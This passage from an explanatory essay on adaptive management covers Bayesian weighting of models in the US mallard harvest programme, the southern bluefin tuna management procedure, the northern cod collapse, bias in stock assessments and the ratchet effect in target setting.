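where $\sigma$ is the standard error, covering both the prediction and the count.

Suppose two equally weighted models predict 8.0 and 9.0 million birds with a standard error of 0.5 million, and crews count 8.3 million. Then $L_1=e^{-0.18}=0.835$ and $L_2=e^{-0.98}=0.375$, so the weights move to about 0.69 and 0.31. The same result three years in a row would bring the first model's weight to 0.92. If the models had instead predicted 8.3 and 8.4 million, the same count would have moved the weights only to 0.505 and 0.495, because managers can learn very little from a count about which model is better when the predictions are nearly the same.

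### Passive and active learning

In *passive* learning, managers choose the action that looks best under the current weights and learn from the result. In *active* learning, they also consider how much they would learn from each action. If the models predict different results for an action, managers may choose it even though it looks slightly worse.

Suppose two models both predict 8.0 million ducks after another long hunting season. For a short season, one still predicts 8.0 million, because the ducks that hunters spare will die of other causes, and the other predicts 8.5 million. Any count after a long season would fit both models equally well. After a short season, a count of 8.5 million would raise the second model's weight from 0.50 to 0.62, assuming the same standard error as before.

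If the short season halves the harvest, that is a large loss for a modest amount of information, so passive learning isn't necessarily a mistake. Active learning makes more sense when what managers learn would change many later decisions.

### The outer loop

The weights and the hunting season can change every year, but the objective stays the same. Updating the weights changes only the estimate of which outcome an action will produce, whereas retraining a reward model changes the estimate of how good an outcome is. If the objective is wrong, a yearly cycle that works perfectly can therefore make managers more and more effective at pursuing it.

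An adaptive objective, in the sense used so far, requires a second, slower loop that revises the objective itself. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called this *double-loop learning*. A thermostat that switches on the heating below 20 degrees runs the inner loop, and a resident who decides that 20 degrees is too warm and lowers the setting runs the outer one. In duck management, the outer loop also covers the choice of models and options, since managers may find that none of the models on their list is any good.

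### How the mallard programme works

The main population in the programme is the mid-continent mallard, which breeds on the prairies, around the Great Lakes and in other central parts of the continent. Its numbers determine the general duck season in the Mississippi and Central Flyways, two of the four migration routes that the United States uses to organise hunting rules. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2025 Hunting Season* (2024) gives the current objective as the largest total harvest over the long term. This indirectly encourages conservation, because shooting too many ducks now leaves fewer to hunt later.

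Managers choose among four options, and the table gives the rules for the Mississippi Flyway. Its last column shows the mallard count at which the agency's calculation selected each option for 2025, after a liberal season and a count of about 5.25 million ponds. Ponds matter because mallards breed better in wet years.

| Option | Season | Ducks per day | Expected share of adult males shot | Mallards counted |
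|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | None | None | 0.9% | 3.75 million or fewer |
| Restrictive | 30 days | 3 | 5.5% | 4.0 to 4.75 million |
| Moderate | 45 days | 6 | 9.4% | 5.0 million |
| Liberal | 60 days | 6 | 11.1% | 5.25 million or more |

The share under a closed season is above zero because Canadians would still hunt. The agency fills in the last column using *stochastic dynamic programming*. For every combination of mallards, ponds and previous season, this method finds the option with the highest expected harvest from then on, assuming that managers will also choose well in later years. In 2024, crews counted 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the calculation selected the liberal option.

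The cycle has a long delay. Managers used to set the season after seeing that spring's count, but under a decision process adopted in 2013 they choose it in the autumn of the year before. They therefore used the spring 2024 count to set the season that opened in autumn 2025. According to the Fish and Wildlife Service, simulations suggested that the change would not greatly affect results, but the agency had to recalculate its strategy to account for the season already under way when choosing the next one.

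Rulemaking has also been slow, with final rules for the 2018 to 2025 seasons appearing an average of seven days before hunting began. In June 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service published *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting*, a rule that would replace the yearly rulemaking with a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the calculation requires a change. The rule was due to take effect in August unless the agency received significant objections. It keeps the yearly surveys and decisions and does not change the method behind them.

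### What the counts have taught managers

For most of its history, the programme compared four models of mid-continent mallards. In the Ducks Unlimited Podcast's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 11*, Jim Nichols explains that the models combine different accounts of deaths and births. He defends using models by comparing a manager without one to a monkey flipping a coin.

The long-standing disagreement about deaths is over whether hunting deaths are *additive* or *compensatory*. If they are additive, every duck shot adds one death to the total. If they are compensatory, some of those ducks would have died anyway, or their deaths leave the survivors better off. The disagreement about births is over how much crowding reduces them. Under *strong density dependence*, ducks produce many more young per bird when the population is small, so it recovers quickly. Under *weak density dependence*,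 they produce only slightly more.

The evidence became much clearer about births than about deaths. By 2021 the models with weak density dependence had over 99% of the weight, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2022 Hunting Season* (2021). The agency's 2006 report gave additive mortality 58% of the weight and called the evidence equivocal, and by 2021 that weight had risen to 72%. Over those years the odds in favour of additive mortality rose by a factor of about 1.9, less than the factor of 2.2 from the single count in the illustration above.

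The lack of variation in hunting rules probably explains much of this. Wet and dry years occur naturally, and the population has ranged from 6.2 to 11.9 million since 1992, which helps to distinguish between the models of reproduction. Distinguishing between the models of mortality requires years with clearly different harvest rates, but the seasons have been liberal throughout, so the rates have varied little. The example with the long and short seasons shows the same weakness of passive learning.

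Managers have also used monitoring to update their estimates of how season rules affect the harvest. Each year they band some ducks and use the bands that hunters report to estimate what share of the population hunters killed. In 2002 the agency let liberal and moderate seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. It expected this to add about 0.02 to the harvest rate, or two extra birds per hundred. The agency's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2007 Hunting Season* put the increase at 0.009, and the 2024 report put it at 0.004. The 2024 estimate has a standard deviation of 0.006, so the true effect might be zero. The Fish and Wildlife Service cautions that measuring the effect reliably would require an experiment with controls and random assignment.

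The estimates for the other options depend much more on assumptions. According to the 2024 report, managers had no experience with moderate or restrictive seasons, so they scale the predictions for those seasons based on what happens in liberal ones. If hunters take 10% fewer ducks than expected in a liberal season, managers also lower the prediction for a moderate season by 10%. This is a sensible stopgap, but managers still know least about the options they would need in a crisis.

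The agency has since replaced the four models with one *integrated population model*, which combines counts, bands and harvest data to estimate the effect of hunting on survival and the strength of density dependence as continuous quantities. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024* already used it. Managers can now estimate how additive hunting deaths are, rather than only whether they are fully additive. Learning is still passive, and managers can't use the new model to learn about short seasons from years that had none.

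### When managers changed the objective

Until the report for the 2022 season, the objective combined harvest with a goal of 8.5 million mallards. Ducks that hunters shot counted for less when the population was likely to end up below the goal. In simplified form, the value of a year's harvest $H$ was

$$H\times\min\left(1,\frac{N}{8.5}\right),$$

where $N$ is the expected breeding population in millions.

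Suppose hunters can take $0.3N(1-N/12)$ million birds a year from a population of $N$ million without changing its size. If the objective includes only the harvest, the best population is 6 million, which yields 0.9 million birds a year. If it also includes the goal, the best population is 8 million, which yields 0.8 million. The biology is the same in both cases, so no number of bird counts could show which objective is right.

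In *Change To Federal Mallard Pop Goal and Impact on Seasons*, a thread on a hunters' forum, Patterson says the report for the 2023 season dropped the goal. He noticed that the thresholds for liberal seasons had also shifted a long way, and assumed the missing goal was the reason. Other hunters objected that the agency was keeping liberal seasons with fewer ducks. A member of New Jersey's migratory bird council replied that hunting matters less to duck numbers as the number of hunters falls, and that keeping hunters is now an overriding aim. This is one participant's view, not the agency's explanation. The objectives section of the 2024 report states the new objective without mentioning the old one.

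In the terms introduced at the start, dropping the goal looks like replacing an objective, because managers stopped valuing something they had valued before. But the new models came into use at almost the same time and could also have changed the thresholds. Running the new models with the old objective would separate the two effects without new data.

The agency made a comparison of this kind for an earlier revision. In 2003, at the request of the Flyway Councils, which represent the states, it ruled out closed seasons whenever there were at least 5.5 million mallards. Its analysis suggested that closures above that level weren't needed for a sustainable harvest. In 2008 it stopped counting Alaskan birds as part of the population and had to adjust the limit. Subtracting an old Alaskan count gave 5.25 million, but simulations showed that this would make closed seasons 70% more frequent. The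 agency chose 4.75 million because that limit reproduced the performance of the original rule.

The councils also persuaded the agency to drop a "very restrictive" option in 2003. They represent states whose hunters want open seasons, so some of the pressure to revise the rules comes from the people the rules restrict. This raises a worry similar to that of an agent influencing its own reward, but the states have a legitimate say in the objective, and the changes go through public meetings and comment.

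### Other outer-loop revisions

The Atlantic Flyway has twice changed which ducks its harvest rule is based on. In 1995 all four flyways used mid-continent mallards. The Atlantic council objected that its hunters mostly shot other birds, that the rule ignored a large breeding population in the north-east, and that a drought in the middle of the continent could restrict hunting on the east coast (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2022). The flyway then used eastern mallards until 2018. Since then its general season has depended on green-winged teal, wood ducks, ring-necked ducks and goldeneyes, and the objective is 98% of the largest possible combined harvest.

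Outer loops also need data. The Atlantic managers planned to review how much each species should count, based on its importance to hunters in different regions. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report 2022* explains that they postponed the review by two years because they set seasons a year ahead and wanted at least five years of data.

A change of strategy can affect the bag limit more than a change in the number of birds. In 2023 crews counted 2.22 million northern pintails, and the rule allowed hunters one a day in the following year's season. In 2024 they counted 1.97 million, but the rule for 2025 allowed three a day. Between those decisions, the agency had adopted an interim strategy with a new population model, and under it the 2023 count would also have allowed three.

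### Predictions, outcomes and the missing comparison

The programme gives fairly good evidence that repeated monitoring can improve predictions. It settled the question about reproduction, reduced an overestimate of the effect of longer dates, and gave managers an explicit record of what they had expected. It also seems to have reduced long-standing disputes over the rules, according to *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, a U.S. Geological Survey review written after 20 years. The Geological Survey helps run the programme, so the review isn't independent, and the forum thread suggests that some hunters still distrust the programme.

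Managers need new counts to correct their predictions. The pandemic prevented the main survey in 2020 and 2021, so managers set the 2022 season using a predicted 8.62 million mid-continent mallards. In 2023, crews counted 6.22 million. The lower count doesn't prove that the prediction was wrong, because two years had passed, but without a survey managers could not have corrected it.

The outcomes are harder to interpret. The agency's models project a long-run average of 7.79 million mid-continent mallards under the current strategy, which is below the old goal. The counts in 2023 and 2024 were lower still. Outdoor News (2025) and HuntingLife report figures of 6.55 million in 2025 and 5.9 million in 2026 for the traditional survey area, which covers a slightly different population.

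A decline does not by itself show that the harvest rule failed. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* summarises the views of biologists who blame drought and the loss of wetlands, and who say that the current harvest has much less influence. Ducks Unlimited is a conservation group with many hunters among its members, so it may be inclined to play down the effect of hunting, but the counts do tend to rise and fall with the amount of water. If the biologists are right, no harvest rule could have done much to prevent the decline, and it is also hard to credit the rule for the years when mallards were plentiful.

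The adaptive rule is also hard to distinguish from a very simple fixed one. The Arkansas Game and Fish Commission says that liberal 60-day seasons have been in place since 1995, through high and low counts, although the first two seasons must have been shorter, because the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service added days to the liberal option in 1997. Liberal seasons continued in 2025 and 2026. The Service's latest listed report covers the 2027 season (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Scott Boomer*), and HuntingLife says that it points to liberal seasons in all four flyways again.

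Always choosing the liberal option would have led to the same choices, with no models, weights or optimisation. The current table would have led to them too. If the previous season was liberal, the table prescribes another liberal season whenever the counts are at least 6 million mallards and 3 million ponds, and no mallard count in the agency's series since 1992 has been below 6.2 million.

The two rules would differ if the population fell to about 5 million, because only the adaptive rule would then shorten the season. That protection may be valuable, but managers haven't had to use it. Patterson thought moderate or restrictive seasons were close when the agency dropped the goal. If so, dropping it postponed the first real test of whether the programme would restrict hunting when its original objective required it.

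The adaptive rule may also have prevented unnecessary restrictions. The restrictive option copies the rules of 1988 to 1993, and without the programme, managers might have returned to those rules in a later dry year. Nobody knows what they would have done, so the size of this benefit is a guess.

A controlled experiment would be difficult because ducks from different breeding areas mix during the hunting season, so a simulation is more practical. Managers could run the adaptive rule, a permanent liberal season and a simple rule with fixed thresholds through the same sequences of wet and dry years, under each of the old models and the new one, and compare harvests, closures and duck numbers. The simulation would also include populations that respond in ways none of the models predicts. If the rule with fixed thresholds did nearly as well as the adaptive rule, most of the benefit would come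 from counting the ducks each year rather than from updating the models.

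## What adaptive management has achieved in fisheries and conservation

The mallard programme has kept up its yearly cycle for three decades, but most attempts at adaptive management never got that far. Walters (2007), in *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, reviewed more than 100 of them, on problems ranging from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. He judged most to be failures, in the sense that nobody had ever carried out an experimental programme in those cases. This test is strict because Walters treats each policy choice as a deliberate, large-scale experiment. The mallard programme might fail it too, since its hunting seasons have been liberal throughout.

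### How few projects completed the cycle

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, used a looser test and still found few examples. They found 1,336 articles on biodiversity and ecosystems that referred to adaptive management, but only 61 explicitly claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. Even these 13 varied widely in whether they worked from a model of the ecosystem, kept monitoring going and compared different actions. The search would have missed good programmes that were never written up, so the true number is probably higher.

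The number of projects that count as adaptive management also depends on the definition. Rist, in *Adaptive management*, describes the approach as management that aims to increase knowledge and reduce uncertainty. Many projects that use the name do less. In most invasive species projects described as adaptive, managers set objectives, act and monitor the population, but don't use models to forecast the results or represent their uncertainty. They would notice that an action had failed, but might not learn why.

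Walters traces most of the failures to three institutional problems:

- Agencies didn't have the resources for the extra monitoring that large experiments need.
- Decision makers were unwilling to admit how uncertain they were.
- Nobody was willing to do all the hard work of planning and running a complicated new programme.

In the few cases where managers carried out an experimental plan, monitoring was a serious problem. The high failure rate is therefore mostly evidence that institutions find adaptive management hard to start and sustain, and provides little evidence of how well the method works once it is running.

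A legal mandate for adaptive management doesn't ensure interest in monitoring. Walters gives the example of California's marine reserves in a later comment in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*. The law required an adaptive approach, and many interested groups helped choose the size and location of the protected areas. The monitoring that would show which areas were doing any good attracted much less interest.

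### Testing a rule before adopting it

An experiment on a real fishery is slow, expensive and risky. *Management strategy evaluation* moves most of the experimenting onto a computer:

1. Scientists build several *operating models*, which are simulated fisheries that differ in things nobody knows for sure, such as how well a small stock breeds.
2. From each model they generate the monitoring data that managers would receive, including realistic errors.
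3. A candidate rule turns those data into a catch limit, the simulated fleet fishes, and the cycle repeats for several decades.
4. Scientists compare the candidates on total catch, year-to-year changes and the risk to the stock, and look for a rule that does reasonably well in every model.

The rule uses only the simulated data, but the scientists also know the size of the simulated stock. This lets them measure the gap between the proxy and the outcome exactly, which they can't do for a real stock.

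Suppose a stock of 100 units grows by 10% a year before fishing. The rule sets the yearly catch at 20 units times the square of the ratio between the current *catch rate* (the catch per day of fishing) and its starting level. In model A, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock. In model B, crews keep finding the remaining schools, so halving the stock lowers the catch rate by only 16%.

| Years of fishing | Stock in model A | Stock in model B | Catch rate in model B |
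|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 70 | 51 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 60 | 11 | 0.57 |

In model A, the stock levels off near 50 units, where the catch equals the growth. In model B, the rule cuts the catch every year but not by enough, and the fish run out in the thirteenth year. Someone who tested the rule only in model A would have adopted it.

The method can test a rule only against problems that somebody thought to model. A good rule therefore needs a way for managers to notice when the real fishery has moved outside the tested range.

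### Southern bluefin tuna

Fleets from several countries catch southern bluefin tuna, the only one of the seven major tuna species listed as endangered, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025). TRAFFIC's *A review of the southern bluefin tuna fishery* reports that the quotas meant to protect it gradually shrank during the 1980s, but the population kept declining.

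The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) now sets the total catch limit. Between 2002 and 2011 it developed a *management procedure*, a rule agreed in advance for calculating the limit from monitoring data. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) reports that scientists tested candidate procedures on scenarios from pessimistic to optimistic. It describes the resulting procedure as the first comprehensively evaluated rule for an internationally managed tuna stock.

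That first rule, the Bali Procedure, guided the limits for 2012 to 2020. Its replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, has a 50% chance in simulation of bringing the stock to 30% of its original size by 2035. It uses three kinds of data, which CCSBT's *Non-Technical Summary of the Cape Town Procedure* describes:

- **Gene-tagging** estimates the number of two-year-olds. Scientists take tissue from young fish, release them, and later look for the same DNA in the catch. If they sampled and released 5,000 fish, later tested 10,000 and found 25 matches (invented numbers), there would be about 5,000 × 10,000 / 25 = 2 million fish of that age.
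- **Close-kin mark-recapture** uses DNA to find parents and their offspring, and half-siblings. The more adults there are, the less likely it is that any given adult is the parent of any given juvenile, so a small share of matches points to a large spawning stock.
- **Catch rates** of Japanese longline boats, after statistical adjustment, indicate how many fish there are of the ages those boats catch.

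Each kind of data contributes to a multiplier on the current limit. CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) gives the calculation for 2027 to 2029. The average gene-tagging estimate, 1.83 million, was between the rule's bounds of 1 and 2.6 million, so it had no effect on the limit. Close-kin data added 0.008 and catch rates added 0.361, for a multiplier of 1.370. This would have raised the limit of 20,647 tonnes by 7,633 tonnes, but the rule caps changes at 3,000 tonnes. The recommended limit was therefore 23,647 tonnes, which the members adopted in 2026.

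CCSBT judges whether the stock has recovered using a stock assessment that is separate from the rule, most recently in 2026. It reports that the stock's capacity to reproduce is now about 28% of what it was before fishing, with an uncertainty range of 21% to 37%. The estimate in 2023 was 23%. The stock is now projected to reach its target by 2028, seven years early.

The stock's low point is less clear than its recent trend. CCSBT's history of the rule puts the stock at about 5% of its original spawning biomass in 2010. But its *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) gives 10% in 2009, using the measure of reproductive output that scientists have reported since 2017. Both accounts give 20% for 2020, so the stock either doubled or quadrupled in that decade, depending on the measure. The 10% figure is the one to compare with today's 28%.

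### The rule or the earlier cuts?

It is tempting to credit the rule with this recovery, but the order of events makes that difficult.

| Fishing years | Yearly limit (tonnes) | How members set it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2007 | 14,925 | Negotiation |
| 2007–2009 | 11,810 | Negotiation |
| 2010–2011 | 9,449 on average | Negotiation |
| 2012–2014 | 10,449, rising to 12,449 | Bali Procedure |
| 2015–2017 | 14,647 | Bali Procedure |
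| 2018–2020 | 17,647 | Bali Procedure |
| 2021–2023 | 17,647 | Cape Town Procedure |
| 2024–2026 | 20,647 | Cape Town Procedure |
| 2027–2029 | 23,647 | Cape Town Procedure |

Members made both cuts, 37% in all, before they had a rule, and every change since then has been an increase. The Australian industry association, ASBTIA, says the large cuts in 1988, 2006 and 2009 made the increases possible. Other evidence supports this, though an industry body might be expected to stress its own sacrifices. When members agreed to the limit of 9,449 tonnes, projections already showed the spawning stock slowly increasing on average at that level of catch. At about the time the rule took effect, CCSBT reported that fishing pressure had fallen below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, longline catch rates had been rising since 2007, and more young fish were surviving.

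The age of the fish is another reason for doubt. The assessment also tracks the total weight of tuna aged ten or older, and any fish in that group in 2020 had hatched by 2010, before the rule set its first limit. The rule could have helped those fish only by restricting how many of them the fleets caught as the fish grew.

That restriction may still have been valuable. Members want larger quotas once a stock begins to improve, and under the rule the limit grew to two and a half times its lowest level while the stock kept rising. A permanent limit of 9,449 tonnes would probably have rebuilt the stock faster, but members would have caught much less. The most useful comparison would be with the limits members would have negotiated without a rule, but those are unknown. The recovery started mostly because of the cuts, and the rule probably helped keep it from ending too soon.

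### Catch rates that stay high

Nearly all of the latest increase came from catch rates, one of the three kinds of data. Without their contribution, the multiplier would have raised the limit by about 174 tonnes instead of 3,000.

*Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2025) explains why those catch rates are hard to interpret. Japanese boats have fished in fewer places and at fewer times since about 1990, so the statistical model has to estimate what they would have caught everywhere else. For 2022 to 2024, it predicted high catch rates in areas where nobody fished. The index for 2024 was the highest since the series began in 1969, at the edge of the range scientists had used to test the rule.

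Four-year-old fish strongly influenced the recent values. There may be more of them, but crews with larger quotas may also be keeping small fish that they used to release. If so, a higher limit raises the recorded catch rate, which then raises the next limit. This would distort the data even if nobody intended it.

The commission's rules provide for *exceptional circumstances*, in which the data fall outside the tested range and scientists reconsider the limit. In 2026 they decided that the 2025 catch rate qualified, but kept their advice because the trend was positive and the risk to the stock therefore low. This argument is weak on its own, because the catch rate may be misleadingly high. The decision still looks reasonable, because the rule would have recommended the full 3,000 tonnes even if the catch-rate component had been 60% smaller. The 2026 assessment also put fishing pressure at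 about 55% of the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, though it isn't fully independent because it uses some of the same monitoring data as the rule.

Northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, is the best-known case of managers trusting catch rates too much. After Canada took control of waters out to 200 miles in 1977, scientists expected the stock to rebuild, and through much of the 1980s the catch rates of offshore trawlers seemed to confirm this. Research surveys were less encouraging, and inshore fishermen complained that the cod weren't arriving. Scientists relied heavily on the trawlers' catch rates to estimate the stock, so their estimates were much too high. In 1992 the government closed the fishery, and tens of thousands of people lost their work.

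The trawlers went where the fish were rather than sampling the sea at random, and with good equipment they could find dense schools even when few were left. The cod also bunched together more tightly as their numbers fell, which George Rose and David Kulka called *hyperaggregation* in 1999. Catch rates in the remaining schools could therefore rise while the stock collapsed, a more extreme version of model B. The people pushing up the catch were also producing the data used to limit it, without planning to mislead anyone. Scientists still disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse.

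By 1989 scientists had realised that they had overestimated the stock and advised a limit of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government, worried about jobs, set it at 235,000. A rule agreed in advance might have prevented that decision, but it would not have helped in the years before, when it would have relied on inflated catch rates. Tuna managers are better placed because gene-tagging and close-kin data don't depend on how quickly crews find fish.

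Those programmes cost money, however, and even one of the most admired examples of adaptive management has run into the first problem on Walters's list. CCSBT reduced funding for gene-tagging in 2024, and Preece and colleagues warned that continuing with less data would require developing and testing a new rule. In 2025 its scientific committee strongly recommended restoring the programme and arranging long-term funding for it.

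### Assessments that overstate recovery

Tuna managers use the stock assessment as their outcome measure, and such assessments can be biased too. In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) compared scientists' original stock estimates for 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same years. The later assessments could use evidence from the intervening years. If there were many young fish in 2010, for example, crews should have caught plenty of older ones by 2016.

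The original estimates were roughly right for sustainably fished stocks but generally too high for stocks that were overfished, of low value or in warming regions. Many reported recoveries of overfished stocks shrank or disappeared in the later assessments. For example, scientists might estimate a stock at 30 units in 2010 and 36 in 2015, an increase of 20%. A later assessment might revise those figures to 28 and 26, a decline. If a harvest rule had raised the catch limit because of the supposed recovery, it would have made the decline worse.

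In *Taking stock of global fisheries*, Froese and Pauly (2024) support this conclusion and argue that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how fast they recover. One reason for caution is that the later estimate can also be wrong. It usually comes from a similar model, which may repeat some of the same errors, and scientists sometimes change the model as well as the data. The comparison understates the bias if both assessments are too high and exaggerates it if the later one is too low.

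Individual fisheries can also differ from the average. Even before this dispute, Hilborn (2007), in *Moving to Sustainability by Learning from Successful Fisheries*, described a split between academic ecologists, who saw almost universal failure, and scientists, many of them in fisheries agencies, who saw many failures but also numerous successes. Southern bluefin tuna was overfished, and Edgar and colleagues found that estimates for overfished stocks were too high. A simple check is whether the assessment planned for 2029 still estimates the 2026 stock at about 28%.

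### When good results raise the next target

Tuna fleets benefit from good readings, which raise the amount they may catch. By contrast, people who have to meet a target have a reason to hold back if good results this year mean a harder target next year. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Martin Weitzman published an influential analysis of it in 1980. He had in mind planned economies, where a factory that beat its quota could expect a higher one.

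In a simple version of his model, a worker earns a bonus of 1 for each unit of output above the target. After each period, the target moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from its old value to the latest result. The worker values a bonus one period later at a fraction $\delta$ of the same bonus now. One extra unit of output earns 1 immediately. It also raises the next target by $\lambda$, the one after by $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and so on, and every increase reduces a later bonus. What remains of the incentive is

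$$1-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\delta^k\lambda(1-\lambda)^{k-1}=\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta(1-\lambda)}.$$

Suppose the target moves halfway to the last result and $\delta=0.9$. The extra unit reduces the worker's reward by 0.45 in the next period, 0.20 in the one after and 0.09 in the third. These reductions total 0.82 over all future periods, which leaves about 18% of the incentive that a fixed target would give.

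| How far the target moves towards the last result | Incentive left |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% |
| One tenth of the way | 53% |
| Half-way | 18% |
| All the way | 10% |

Patient workers hold back more. With $\delta=0.99$ and a target that moves halfway, only 2% of the incentive is left. A worker in the last period before retirement keeps all of it because there are no later targets.

This is a drawback of fast updating that the earlier tracking model left out. In that model, moving the proxy about 31% of the way towards each new reading was the best compromise between lag and noise. If the readings came from a person whose bonus depended on the proxy, with $\delta=0.9$, updating at that speed would leave only 26% of the incentive. The target would also closely track readings that understate what the person could do.

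There is evidence that people behave like this. The sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in an American machine shop in the 1940s, described in 1952 how the men there limited their piecework earnings to about $1.25 an hour because they believed management would cut the rate for the job if they earned more. Jan Bouwens and Peter Kroos reported in 2011 that store managers at a retail chain who had sold a lot in the first three quarters of the year eased off in the fourth, which helped them get a lower target for the next year. Some slowdown after an unusually good start would happen by chance, so this kind of evidence needs careful comparison.

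Laboratory experiments can control for that. In one by Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval, also from 2011, participants playing workers limited their output substantially when the participants playing firms could respond to high output by demanding more. The effect almost disappeared when firms had to compete for workers or workers had to compete for jobs. This suggests that the ratchet is strongest for those who are stuck with whoever sets their target, as government departments and divisions of large companies often are.

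### Committing to a rule in advance

Announcing the updating rule in advance doesn't remove the ratchet effect. The calculation above already assumes that the worker knows the formula and that management keeps to it. A promise helps only if it weakens the link between a person's results and their later targets. Management can promise to keep the target fixed for several years, or to base it on the results of other people doing similar work. In fisheries, data from scientific sampling similarly reduce the fleet's influence over the signal.

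Committing to a procedure in advance can also help against political pressure. In 1989 Canadian ministers could set the cod limit at nearly twice the scientific advice because they made a new decision each year, knowing that a lower limit would mean job losses. The tuna commission agreed on its procedure before anyone knew which limits it would produce. Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit, told Mongabay that the commission has been the "gold standard" for developing such rules. According to Mongabay, members still argue about how to divide the total catch, but not about its size. The cap on changes and the three-year periods also give fleets time to plan.

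Committing to a rule in advance means it can keep running on bad data. Members need some exceptions so they can respond to a distorted catch rate, but exceptions that are too loose would let them escape any limit they disliked. CCSBT tries to avoid both problems by defining the main exceptions in terms of the range of data used to test the rule. Nobody yet knows how well this holds under pressure, because members have never had to accept a smaller catch under the rule.
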